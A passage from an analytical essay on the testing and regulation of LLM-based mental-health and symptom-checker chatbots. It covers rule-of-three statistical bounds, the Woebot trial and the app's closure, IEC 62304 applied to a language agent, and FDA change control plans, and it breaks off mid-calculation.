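The trial can't be used to estimate r for rule-breaking replies, because there were none. But the bottom row can also be read as a limit on the share of people affected, rather than the share of replies. If the 81 participants are independent of each other, at most 3.6% of similar people would get one or more rule-breaking replies in two weeks, however those replies cluster. Among 100,000 users, that would allow up to 3,600 people. The true number may well be far lower, but this trial can't show it.

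The bound applies only to users who are similar to the participants and use the app as they did. The trial admitted only adults in the United States who could read and write English, and it excluded those at the highest risk of suicide.

### Why testing cannot reach very rare failures

To show that dangerous replies occur less than once in 100,000, a company needs 300,000 independent replies without a failure (by the rule of three, 3/0.00001), which is 136 times as many as Woebot Health reviewed. At 27 replies per person, that would take about 11,000 participants. If each participant counts as only one independent observation, it would take 300,000.

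A single failure during testing raises the requirement to about 474,000 replies. The test is designed to give a product that only just meets the target a 5% chance of passing. Even a product ten times safer than the target would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli, of a NASA research center, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that standard statistical methods would require exorbitant amounts of testing for life-critical software. A common target for airliners is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that with the rule of three would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

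Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* argues that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are fairly modest. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had made the same point in 1993 with a simple calculation. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees n runs without a failure should put the chance of another n such runs at only about 50%. On that reasoning, a second Woebot trial of the same size would have had about an even chance of finding at least one broken rule.

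Layers of guardrails can get around this only if the checks fail independently. In that case, if two checks each miss one bad reply in 100, together they should miss one in 10,000, and testers could measure each separately with a modest sample. Butler and Finelli made the same point about running several separately written programs side by side in the hope that they would not all fail at once. Woebot's Spanish replies show how checks could fail together. A message in Spanish passed the topic classifier, the model answered in Spanish, and if the banned words were all English, the last check could not have caught an offensive reply.

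Language models can now simulate patients, which makes it practical to run 300,000 test conversations. But simulated patients may not write what real ones would, and people can't read all the replies, so another model has to grade them. If the grading model can't detect a certain kind of failure, it will miss that failure wherever it occurs in the test.

The prospects are better for ordinary faults. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can measure reliability in at least some meaningful cases, though probably not all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A company can feasibly show that fewer than one reply in 1,000 breaks a rule, since that takes about 3,000 independent replies with no violations. That may be enough for clumsy or irrelevant replies, but it is nowhere near enough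 for replies that could contribute to a death. For those, the company needs other arguments, such as a design that never passes certain messages to the model.

### The models were already on their way out

An ethics board approved the trial on June 22, 2023. On July 6, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they would retire text-davinci-003 and text-curie-001. The first participants joined on October 4, 90 days after the announcements.

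OpenAI shut down its own copies of the two models on January 4, 2024, according to its *Deprecations*, but the trial used Microsoft's copies, which stayed available longer. Microsoft's *Announcing Updates to Azure OpenAI Service Models* (keijik, 2023) first gave July 5, 2024 as the end date. Its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* later moved the date up to June 14, and Microsoft now lists both models as retired on that day. Woebot Health's team submitted its paper four months later, and by the time the journal published it in May 2025, nobody could buy access to the system it described.

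OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement for both models. It later scheduled that model to shut down on September 28, 2026, and suggested gpt-5-mini as one of two successors. The August 2025 version of gpt-5-mini is due to shut down on December 11, 2026.

Microsoft's policy is to retire most models 18 months after launch, with no extensions. It names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, so that customers get the best model available at the time. The Woebot trial took more than 19 months from its first participant to publication. If a company started a similar trial on the day a model launched, the model could be retired before the results were published.

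Microsoft promises that a model's weights stay fixed once it is generally available, so the maker of a health product need not worry about gradual change. The danger comes when Microsoft retires the model. On its standard service, a customer can let the software switch to the new model automatically or refuse the switch, in which case the product stops working on the retirement date. The customer gets a warning, which NEDA did not get with Tessa. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action, and it sometimes sells continued access to an old one.

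Retirement doesn't make the Woebot result false, but nobody can now add participants to lower the 0.14% bound, or replay the "hungover" conversation to see how often the model gives that answer. The count of zero failures applies only to the combination of models, prompts and filters that was tested. A newer model may follow the prompt's rules more reliably, as most developers would expect, but it would be a different product from the one in the trial.

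Running the saved messages through the new model works only for the first reply in a conversation. After that, the saved messages are answers to what the old model wrote, and a real user would have answered the new model differently. The test scripts, the review method and the classifier for dangerous messages can all be reused with a new model, so a second trial would be cheaper than the first, but it would still need new conversations with people.

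A maker can avoid the forced retirement of its model by running its own copy of one whose weights are public. It then has to maintain that copy and accept that its product will fall behind newer ones.

### The end of the app

Woebot Health never released the generative version to the public. In March 2024 the company added a note to its summary of the trial, saying that the live product used no language model to generate replies. In a separate statement of principles, it said that it used generated text only in studies supervised by an ethics board.

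The scripted app closed as well. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported in April that the company would retire the app on June 30 and anonymize all account data after July 31. In 2021 the FDA had given Woebot Health a Breakthrough Device designation for a postpartum depression treatment. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and faster review, but not permission to sell the treatment.

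Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that founder Alison Darcy attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization. Adding generative AI made this harder, because the agency had given no guidance on how to test products built on language models. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) reports Darcy's broader view that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it.

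This is one side's account of a business decision. The company did lack guidance, since the FDA asked for comments on a framework for testing generative devices only in August 2026, more than a year after the app closed. But according to Aguilar, the cost of authorization was already a problem before the company tried to add generative features. New rules for language models would not have solved that. The maker of a script also has to show that it helps patients, which probably costs much more than verifying the script.

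Darcy kept the company going with a team of nine, who are working on a new product that will fall outside the FDA's authority.

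## IEC 62304: the medical software standard applied to a language agent

IEC 62304 is the main international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2006 and amended it in 2015. Compliance is voluntary, but regulators generally expect it, and the FDA formally recognizes the 2015 version, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026). If Tessa had been a medical device and its maker had followed the standard, its operator would have needed an approved change request before adding generated answers.

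The standard governs how a maker works. AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the American edition, defines compliance as carrying out every process and task that applies to the software's safety class. The maker chooses its own methods, team structure and document formats. An assessor checks compliance largely by reading the maker's documents.

According to its abstract, IEC's *Medical device software* (2006) does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software. A company can therefore comply fully with the standard without showing that its product helps patients, which it has to show separately under device law and other standards.

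### One requirement, two products

Suppose a company has the requirement "If the patient reports chest pain, advise emergency care" and builds two symptom checkers to meet it.

One is a script that displays the question "Do you have chest pain?" with buttons for yes and no. Pressing "Yes" shows the patient a prewritten instruction to call an ambulance.

The other is an agent that lets patients type whatever they like. It consists of:

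- a hosted model, meaning a foundation model that runs on another company's servers;
- a system prompt, the standing instructions that the product sends to the model with every message, including "If the patient reports chest pain, tell them to call an ambulance now";
- document retrieval, a search that finds relevant passages in a collection of clinical guidelines and adds them to the model's input;
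- two tools, which are programs the model can call with a structured request. One books appointments and the other alerts a nurse.

### Safety class and requirements

The safety class determines how many of the standard's tasks apply. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the text of the amendment, bases it on the worst harm to which the software could contribute:

- Class A: the software can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or the resulting risk is acceptable.
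- Class B: the risk is unacceptable, but the worst possible harm is a non-serious injury.
- Class C: the risk is unacceptable, and the worst possible harm is death or serious injury.

Both symptom checkers are in Class C, because a patient who is having a heart attack and gets no warning may die. When assigning the class, the maker has to assume that the software will fail, so only safeguards outside the software can lower the class, not a more accurate model. A nurse who reads every conversation within minutes might be such a safeguard.

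The requirements come next, and they have to be unambiguous and testable. In the script, a patient "reports chest pain" by pressing "yes". For the agent, somebody has to decide whether "my chest feels tight", "it hurts when I press on my ribs" and "Dad had chest pain last year" count. They must also decide which replies count as advising emergency care. "You may want to see a doctor" should not. Clinicians can write a guide with examples, but they won't foresee every message.

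### Architecture, detailed design and unit tests

The architecture describes the software's parts and how they connect. In the script, a single arrow in the dialogue graph implements the chest-pain requirement. In the agent, the corresponding part is a sentence in the system prompt, but the model's training and the retrieved passages also affect the reply. A passage about strained chest muscles, for example, could lead the model to reassure a patient who needs an ambulance.

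For Class C software, the maker must identify any separation between parts that is necessary to control risk, and explain how it keeps that separation effective. The company could use such a separation to meet the requirement without relying on the model. A separate program could check each message for signs of chest pain and display the prewritten ambulance advice itself, whatever the model writes. (UpDoc, a conversational agent that the FDA has cleared, leaves its dose calculation to fixed rules.) The company could then test the display of the advice as thoroughly as in the script, but recognizing chest pain in free text would remain a statistical task, as it was for the classifier in Woebot.

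Class C also requires a detailed design, which must give programmers enough information to build each unit correctly. A unit is the smallest part the maker chooses to divide the software into. For the script, a unit's design might be one row in a table: question 4, answer "yes", show the ambulance message. The unit test supplies that answer and checks that the software shows the ambulance message.

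Much of the agent is ordinary software that the company can design and test in the same way, including the tools, the search code and the code that assembles the model's input. For instance, a test can show that the chest-pain sentence is still in the input after the program drops older messages from a long conversation.

The company can't write a detailed design for the model itself because nobody there builds it. The company can design the interface, specifying what the product sends, what form the answer must take, and what happens if none arrives. For example, if the model's servers go down, the product could show a fixed message with the emergency number.

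### When a pass becomes a rate

Integration tests check how the parts work together. Suppose the agent tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and also books an appointment for Thursday. The booking tool has worked as specified, but the patient has received contradictory advice, a fault that only a test of the whole exchange would reveal.

System tests then check the finished software against its requirements. IEC 62304 requires the maker to confirm that it has tested or otherwise verified every requirement, that it has recorded which test covers which requirement, and that the results meet "the required pass/fail criteria". The test record must include the expected result, the software version and the test setup, so that someone can repeat the test.

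For the script, the tester presses "yes", sees the ambulance message and records a pass.

For the agent, the expected result has to be a criterion, such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance now", rather than a fixed text. A person or another model checks each reply against it. One passing reply proves little, because both the patients' wording and the model's answers vary. The company therefore needs to test the agent on a large set of varied messages and measure the failure rate.

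If the agent handles 3,000 independent chest-pain messages without a miss, the company could use the rule of three to claim a miss rate below one in 1,000. The company also needs a second set of messages from people without chest pain, because an agent that sends everybody to the hospital would pass the first test.

The standard's rules on system testing don't forbid this. They require records that let someone repeat a test, but they don't require the product to give the same output every time. The maker also sets the pass criterion, which can be "no misses in 3,000 messages". But the requirement, which had no exceptions for the script, now allows the agent to miss some patients, and someone at the company has to decide how many are acceptable.

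### What traceability shows

Traceability is the recorded link from each requirement to the design, the tests and their results. The agent can have all of these links. An assessor can trace the chest-pain requirement to the sentence in the system prompt, then to the 3,000 test messages and the result.

The link between a requirement and the prompt is weaker than the link between a requirement and a script. Deleting the arrow from the script removes the ambulance message, but if the sentence is deleted from the system prompt, the model may still recommend an ambulance because it learned to do so in training. A new instruction such as "avoid alarming patients" might also stop the model from giving that advice, even with the chest-pain sentence still in place. The record shows which sentence the designers intended to produce the behavior, but that sentence may have little effect.

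The company can find out by running the chest-pain messages with and without the sentence. If the results are the same, the behavior comes from the model's training. It would help to know this before changing models, since the replacement might behave differently.

### Release and version control

Before release, the maker must finish all verification, document the known faults that remain, record the version, archive the software and ensure that it can reproduce the release. The company could rebuild the scripted product from stored files ten years later, but for the agent it can archive everything except the model. Once the provider retires the model, nobody outside that provider can run the released product again, as happened with Woebot's generative version.

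Configuration management tracks the versions of every part. In Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Christian Kaestner, a member of the team revising the standard, says the draft clarifies that makers must control whatever they need to recreate the software. The agent's makers would have to control many items.

| Item | How to identify the version | How it might change without new code |
|---|---|---|
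| Hosted model | Dated model name | The provider retires it |
| Model settings, such as temperature | Saved settings file | The provider changes a default |
| System prompt | Numbered text file | Someone edits it on an administration page |
| Guideline collection | List of documents and their dates | A medical society updates a guideline |
| Search software and index | Version number and settings | The company rebuilds the index |
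| Descriptions of the tools, which the model reads | Numbered text file | Someone rewords a description |
| The tools themselves | Release number | A clinic changes its booking system |
| Content filters | Version number, if the provider gives one | The provider adjusts a filter |
| Test messages and grading instructions | Numbered files | Someone corrects a label |

IEC 62304 includes "control data" in its definition of a software item, and a system prompt that controls the product's replies fits that description. An edit to the prompt should therefore go through a change request, approval and new tests. The prompt is easy to overlook because it looks like ordinary text and anyone can edit it.

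The tests also have to cover more than the edited sentence. Changing one reply in a script leaves the others as they were, but telling the agent to keep replies short could make it leave out the ambulance advice. The company should therefore rerun the chest-pain messages even after an edit unrelated to chest pain. The standard requires retesting after changes for all three safety classes.

The guideline collection may be updated every week, and rerunning every test each time would be expensive. The company can instead repeat only the search for each test message. If the search returns the same passages as before, the model's input has not changed, and the old result still applies. The company needs new replies only for messages whose passages have changed.

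Whether a change also needs a regulator's approval depends on device law rather than on IEC 62304.

### Maintenance and problem reports

The standard treats maintenance as being as important as development. AAMI explains in the introduction that this is because many incidents with devices in use stem from servicing or maintenance, including inappropriate updates and upgrades. Tessa's upgrade is a good example.

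A problem report is a record of behavior that a user or other interested person believes is unsafe, unsuitable for the intended use or contrary to the specification. Sharon Maxwell's screenshots of Tessa would have qualified. The maker investigates each report, informs the people affected, makes any fix through change control, verifies that the fix worked and looks for trends.

A developer can reproduce a script's failure from the patient's answers alone. To reproduce an agent's failure, the developer needs the whole conversation, the version of every item in the table above, the passages the search returned and the tools' responses. If the developer didn't save these at the time, it may never be able to reproduce the failure.

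Confirming a repair takes many replays. Suppose the agent misses chest pain in one out of ten attempts at a particular message. If the company makes a change that has no effect and replays the message once, the agent will still pass 90% of the time. By the rule of three, the company needs about 300 replays without a miss to show that the agent now fails on that message less than 1% of the time. Those replays don't test other ways of describing the same pain.

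### The foundation model as software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for generally available software that wasn't developed for the device, and for older software without adequate development records. A hosted general-purpose model fits the first description. However, the maker can't classify its entire medical software system as SOUP, so a company that sells a hosted model with a system prompt and little else still has to specify and test the combination itself.

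MedDeviceGuide, a website for device makers, outlines the main duties for such components. These duties work well for a component like a published software library that calculates dates.

| Duty | Date library | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Specify what the device needs from the component | "Return the number of days between two dates" | The company can specify speed, answer format and behavior on test messages |
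| Identify the version | Version number, plus a checksum of the file | A dated name, which the customer has to trust |
| Review known anomalies | Public list of bugs | General reports on the model, plus the company's own tests |
| Evaluate changes | Read the list of changes, test, then upgrade or stay | Test the replacement before the provider's deadline |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. A company that uses a hosted model never receives the model file, so it can't compute a checksum. Even if the provider keeps the weights fixed, as Microsoft promises to, the hardware and filters around the model can still change. The company could send the same few hundred messages every day and look for a shift in the replies, but it would have to compare rates across the replies rather than their exact text.

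Known anomalies are harder still. The standard defines an anomaly as any condition that deviates from what people expect, based on a specification or on "someone's perceptions or experiences". By that definition, every false statement a model makes is an anomaly, and no provider could list them all. Providers publish test scores and general weaknesses, but a device maker can't easily use these like a bug list. If a date library fails on dates before 1900, the maker can check that its product never uses them. But the maker can't tell from a model's error rate on medical questions whether the errors include questions about chest pain.

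Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that many open-source language models are likely to count as SOUP when another company builds them into a device. It warned that showing compliance with IEC 62304 "may prove troublesome" because the necessary documentation may not exist or the device maker may not have it. It added that such products are not exempt from the rules.

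A company that runs its own copy of an open model can at least archive the weights, compute a checksum and decide when to upgrade, while the customer of a hosted model can do none of these. Both still lack a usable list of the model's anomalies and have to find the important ones through their own tests.

### Estimating risk

IEC 62304 relies on ISO 14971 for risk management, and makers must follow both to comply. ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as the introduction to ISO's *Medical devices* (2025) explains. The maker identifies hazardous situations, estimates the risks, adds controls, verifies them and keeps collecting information after release. IEC 62304 also requires the maker to identify which software components could contribute to a hazardous situation and to turn the controls into software requirements, such as the chest-pain requirement.

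Severity is usually easier to judge than probability. Ordinary software doesn't wear out. A faulty script fails every time a patient takes a certain path, and only then, so the chance of failure depends on how many patients take that path. Manufacturers would fix any fault they knew about, so they have to estimate the probability of failure from faults nobody has found. That is why they assume a probability of 1 when setting the safety class. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, notes that manufacturers tend to overlook that this assumption is only for setting the class. They still have to estimate risk for the rest of the analysis.

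This is easier for the agent in one respect, because testers can measure how often it fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 of its 100,000 conversations a year mention chest pain. If the agent misses at most one in 1,000 of these, it misses up to two a year. If one in ten of those patients has an emergency and would have gone to the hospital only on the agent's advice, at most one patient comes to serious harm every five years, on average.

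That number is less precise than it looks. The miss rate applies only to the tested version and to messages like those in the test, and the other two figures may be little more than guesses. The standard also doesn't determine whether one seriously harmed patient every five years is acceptable; ISO 14971 leaves that policy to the company's management.

ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, but its scope statement excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it does not cover these estimates.

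### The second edition

The IEC is preparing a second edition of IEC 62304, but vendors and people close to the work disagree about when it will appear. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* claims that the final-draft stage began in May 2026 and that publication will follow in late 2026 or early 2027.

The official record doesn't support this. An IEC standard normally goes through one or more committee drafts, then a draft for national committees to vote on, and only then a final draft. IEC's *Health software*, the project's entry in the catalog of Serbia's standards body, shows that the project was approved for registration as a committee draft on April 25, 2025. The next date, May 29, 2026, is also for a committee draft.

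The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the first committee draft had drawn almost 1,500 comments and that the working group planned to issue a second within weeks. The institute expects no final draft before 2028 and thinks publication may slip to 2029. The IEC's forecast was October 2028. Kaestner also hopes for 2028, but he notes that an earlier attempt at a second edition stalled because the main parties could not agree. Until the new edition appears, companies have to work with the 2015 version.

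The draft replaces the three safety classes with two "process rigor levels". Level I essentially replaces Class A, and Level II replaces Classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). According to IntuitionLabs, the project's design specification reserves Level I for software that can't contribute to a hazardous situation and puts software that implements a risk control in Level II. Both symptom checkers would therefore be in Level II, and their makers would probably notice little difference.

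Earlier drafts would have made some of the AI material binding. NSF described planning for an AI development life cycle in February 2025, and MedDeviceGuide lists a new clause on AI as well as an annex. But the working draft of July 2026 put the material in an informative annex, which adds no mandatory requirements. IntuitionLabs reports this, citing VDE, the German electrical engineering association that helps run the national committee. Kaestner says the team deliberately kept AI a small part of the standard.

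The draft's scope matters more for a conversational agent. *Medical device software*, the British standards body BSI's page for comments on the draft, lists health software with AI among the products covered, but excludes data quality and the validation of AI's "emergent characteristics or functionality". An agent's ability to hold a medical conversation is arguably such a characteristic, since it came from training rather than explicit programming.

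Newer documents may fill some of these gaps. IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026) sets requirements for managing the data used to train, test or validate a device's AI model. The symptom checker's maker did not train a model, but it could apply these requirements to its 3,000 test messages. DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists a separate draft standard on testing AI-enabled devices, IEC 63450, as open for public comment in Germany from July to September 2026.

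### Whether a process standard can cover any software

OpenRegulatory (2025), which advises makers of medical software, argues that a device built on a language model is just another machine-learning device and needs no new rules. There is a good case for this, because IEC 62304 lets makers choose their own methods and already has a category for components whose inner workings they don't know. Regulators also have plenty of experience with AI-enabled devices that are sometimes wrong, such as programs that look for tumors in scans. The makers of these programs test them on labeled images and report how often they are right.

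But a tumor detector does only one task, so its maker can write a requirement for that task and mark the result on every test image right or wrong. The chest-pain requirement is also easy to test, because someone thought of it in advance and clinicians can largely agree on what a good reply contains. An agent also answers questions that no requirement mentions. The standard's tests check requirements, so a maker could complete every test without trying those questions.

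A reviewer can still catch many unwanted replies in a script by reading them. Tessa's operator could have added the requirement "never recommend a calorie limit" and tested the generative feature thoroughly against it, but only after realizing that the chatbot might recommend one.

OpenRegulatory is therefore right that the maker of an agent can comply with IEC 62304, and complying would be worthwhile. Version control and change requests address the kind of failure that Tessa's upgrade caused, and work the same way whether or not a product is predictable. The verification steps offer less protection than they do for a script, because they cover only the behavior somebody thought to specify.

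## Change control plans: locked and adaptive models under FDA rules

A maker that follows IEC 62304 puts every change through its own change control. US device law determines whether the FDA must also review the change before it reaches patients. Ordinarily, a significantly better model needs a new submission. Under a law enacted in December 2022, the maker can instead ask the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker may make later without a new submission and the tests each change must pass.

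### The ordinary rule

The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance must submit a new 510(k) before any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", and before any major change to its intended use. For software, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) breaks the safety and effectiveness test into four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity?
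2. Does it only bring the software back to the specification the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or require a new or different safeguard against such harm?
4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job?

The maker usually only has to test and document the change if the answer to question 1 or 2 is yes, but usually has to submit a new 510(k) if the answer to question 3 or 4 is yes. The FDA's companion document, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), covers changes of intended use.

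Changes that improve a device can also require a new 510(k). A maker that retrains a model to make it much more accurate probably needs one, because it intends to affect the device's effectiveness. Passing every test doesn't remove the need, because the rule applies to changes that "could" have a significant effect. In one FDA example, a surgical robot stops moving when two position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The maker widens that limit to reduce false stops and concludes from its own analysis that the extra movement is safe. The maker still needs a new 510(k), because it has altered a safeguard against serious harm.

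The maker must also compare each new version with the last one the FDA authorized, rather than with the maker's most recent release. Otherwise, many small changes could add up to a very different device without any single change being large enough to need review.

These questions are harder to answer for a language model than for ordinary code. The FDA notes that putting a new company logo on every screen may affect many parts of a program and still be harmless, and that well-separated modules limit the side effects of a change. A language model has no such modules, so a one-line edit to an agent's prompt can have widespread, harmful effects.

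### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from April 2019, introduced the idea of a change control plan for AI. The AI software that the agency had authorized until then was typically "locked", meaning that it gave the same output for the same input and did not change with use. The paper defines an adaptive algorithm as one that changes its behavior through a defined learning process. The algorithm learns from new data, and an update then puts the new version into use, after which the same input may give a different output.

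A language agent with frozen weights fits neither definition. It can give different replies to the same message, so it isn't locked, and it doesn't learn, so it isn't adaptive.

The plan in the discussion paper had two parts. One described how the algorithm might change, within a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The other described how the maker would make those changes safely. The FDA would even have allowed some changes of intended use, such as moving from spotting early signs of a disease to helping with a definite diagnosis. It ruled out larger changes, such as using software that monitors scar healing to diagnose melanoma.

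The FDA had warned that it might need new legal powers, and Congress granted them in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If a change follows a plan that the FDA has cleared or approved, the maker doesn't need the new 510(k) or premarket approval supplement that the change would otherwise require. The FDA may set performance requirements for such changes and require the maker to give notice if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. The law is narrower than the 2019 proposal because the device must stay within its intended use.

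The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. The main difference, according to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), was that the title now covered AI in general and not only machine learning. The FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025) reports that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The December 2024 text had cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and taken its definition of AI from an executive order by President Biden.

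The plan seems largely unchanged. The FDA's summary of the reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lists the same three parts as before. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a flowchart and example scenarios, which the 2024 text also had. The FDA has proposed similar plans for devices without AI, and Europe and Britain have their own rules on planned changes.

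### What a plan contains

The three parts of a plan are:

- **Description of modifications:** each planned change, the reason for it, and the performance the changed device should have. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The protocol sets the pass criteria in advance.
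- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all of them together, compared with the unmodified device.

Under the protocol, the maker keeps its test data away from the people developing the model and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If a version fails because of the planned change itself, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The FDA also asks how the maker will monitor the device afterwards and whether it has criteria for going back to an earlier version.

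A plan can cover improvements in performance, new sources of input and some changes in use, such as better results for a group of patients within the population already covered. For example, the maker of software that analyzes skin lesions could plan to support more smartphones if their cameras meet a stated minimum. The maker would need a new submission to use a heat-sensing camera that the plan doesn't mention, or to offer patients a product meant for clinicians.

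Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without asking the FDA again, keeping records of them. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

### Automatic and local updates

The FDA says it will consider plans for updates that software makes by itself, but that such updates add complexity. It suggests that makers set clear boundaries on what an automatic update may change. The plan should also state how often updates are expected, which can range from less than once a year to continuously.

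Updates may differ between hospitals or between patients, but the plan has to explain which local conditions justify the difference. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the relevant sites. The plan lists this change and the tests for it, so the maker needs no new submission.

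In a variation on the same example, the maker has to use a different reference standard, which is the method for deciding the right answer. The change is still on the list, but the maker hasn't tested it the way it promised, so the maker has to go back to the FDA.

### A plan for a patient monitor

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples shows how a plan would work for a conventional machine-learning device. Software in an intensive care unit reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies.

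The FDA does not specify the numbers. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of emergencies and the plan sets a margin of two percentage points. The retrained version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and a non-inferiority test must show that its detection rate has not fallen by more than two points. An observed rate of 89% might pass in a very large test but fail in a small one, because a small test can't rule out a true rate of 87%.

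If the new version passes, the maker updates the labeling, tells users about the change and releases it.

The FDA then supposes that retraining has an unplanned result. The monitor detects as many emergencies as before, with as many false alarms, but the maker notices that the monitor can now also predict instability. The maker would need a new submission to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

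The monitor can only sound an alarm, so an agent that gained a new ability could use it in the next conversation, before anyone at the company noticed.

### Six changes to an agent

The symptom checker from the discussion of IEC 62304 has a language model, a prompt, a collection of guidelines, and tools for booking appointments and alerting a nurse. The guidance doesn't discuss most of the changes the checker's maker would want to make, but its general principles suggest the following answers.

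| Change | Can a plan specify it in advance? | Who starts it? | Could it alter the intended use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights for a model the company runs itself | Yes, including the data, method and tests | The company | Not on purpose, but the model may gain abilities |
| A vendor's model update | The tests, but not the new model | The vendor | Yes, without anyone intending it |
| An edited prompt | Narrow kinds of edit | Company staff, or a clinic with access | Yes, with one sentence |
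| New retrieval documents | Approved sources and subjects | The publisher, or whoever manages the collection | Yes, if they cover new treatments or patients |
| A new tool | Only a named tool with stated limits | The company or a clinic | Very likely |
| Memory of one patient | What the agent may store, but not the contents | The patient, by using the agent | Yes, gradually |

New weights are the closest match to the patient monitor. If the company retrains its model on conversations between nurses and patients to recognize chest pain better, it can describe the data, method and test in advance. But if the nurses in those conversations also recommended doses of painkillers, the model may learn to do that too, and it could still pass every chest-pain test.

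A vendor's update is much harder to describe, because the device maker may not know what the next model will be until months before it arrives. The FDA expects a plan to explain how the maker will retrain the model, which the maker can't do if somebody else trains it. The maker also can't be sure that its test cases weren't in the vendor's training data. A version that fails testing must not be released, but this works only if the maker can keep using the old one. If the old model is about to be retired, the maker has to find another replacement, get a new authorization or switch the product off. If it has let the hosting service change models automatically, it could depart from its plan without doing anything. The FDA asked for comments on vendor updates in August 2026.

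A plan could allow prompt edits such as simpler wording or a new clinic phone number, provided the company reruns all the chest-pain messages after each edit. A plan that let the company "improve the prompt as needed" would be too vague. The smallest edits may not need a plan, since PCCPs are only for changes that would otherwise require a submission. But adding "suggest a dose if the patient asks" would give the agent a new medical function.

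New documents are easier to limit. The plan could name the medical societies whose guidelines the agent may use and the conditions they may cover. Software could then add new editions automatically after testing. A guideline on children would fall outside the limits if the agent is for adults. If a hospital adds its own protocols, the plan has to treat that as a local change.

Adding a new tool to the agent is the change that least suits a change control plan. The FDA describes software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Its maker retrains it on the same images to detect collapsed lungs just as accurately, but still needs a new submission because the plan doesn't mention collapsed lungs. Connecting the symptom checker to a second clinic's booking system could be a planned change, since the agent would still be doing the same thing. Letting it renew prescriptions would be a bigger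 change than adding collapsed-lung detection, because it would then be acting on patients' treatment.

Memory may not count as a change. If the agent saves notes about a patient and reads them before the next conversation, its weights stay the same, and one could treat the notes as ordinary input, like a medical record. To the patient, however, the agent does change with use. If someone keeps asking for direct answers about medication, the agent may save a note saying so and give more and more specific advice. Guidance that allows updates for individual patients leaves room to include memory in a change control plan, but the company can't test a separate version for each of 100,000 patients. It could limit what the agent may store and test it with a range of invented histories, including some designed to mislead it.

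### When the model stays the same

Memory is one of many ways a fixed model can come to behave differently. The agent may go on sale in summer and go through its first flu season in December. A clinic may start offering it to much older patients, or one patient may carry on a conversation for 200 messages when the longest test had 30. The inputs are new in each case, though the company hasn't edited anything and the same input would still get the same range of replies.

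FDA rules on changes apply when someone modifies the device, so a shift in what patients write does not trigger a new 510(k) or the tests in a change control plan. However, if the maker promotes the agent for a new population, that could count as a new intended use.

Conventional devices have this problem too. For example, an image classifier may do worse on pictures from an unfamiliar scanner. Its maker can list the compatible scanners and include additional ones in the plan, but nobody can list all the messages that patients may write to a language agent.

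The company can find out which kind of problem it has by rerunning its saved test messages with the agent's memory empty. If the agent fails more of them than before, something in the product has changed, perhaps at the vendor. If it passes as many as before while patient complaints are rising, the cause is more likely to be new kinds of messages or the notes in its memory. Going back to an earlier version would fix the first problem but probably not the second, which requires new test cases and perhaps limits on who uses the agent or how long a conversation can last.

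### Swapping the model

Suppose the vendor retires the symptom checker's model and the company tests a replacement. The old version passed 380 of 400 test cases, or 95%. The new one passes 376 of another 400, or 94%. The observed fall is one percentage point, but both figures come from samples. The standard error of the difference is

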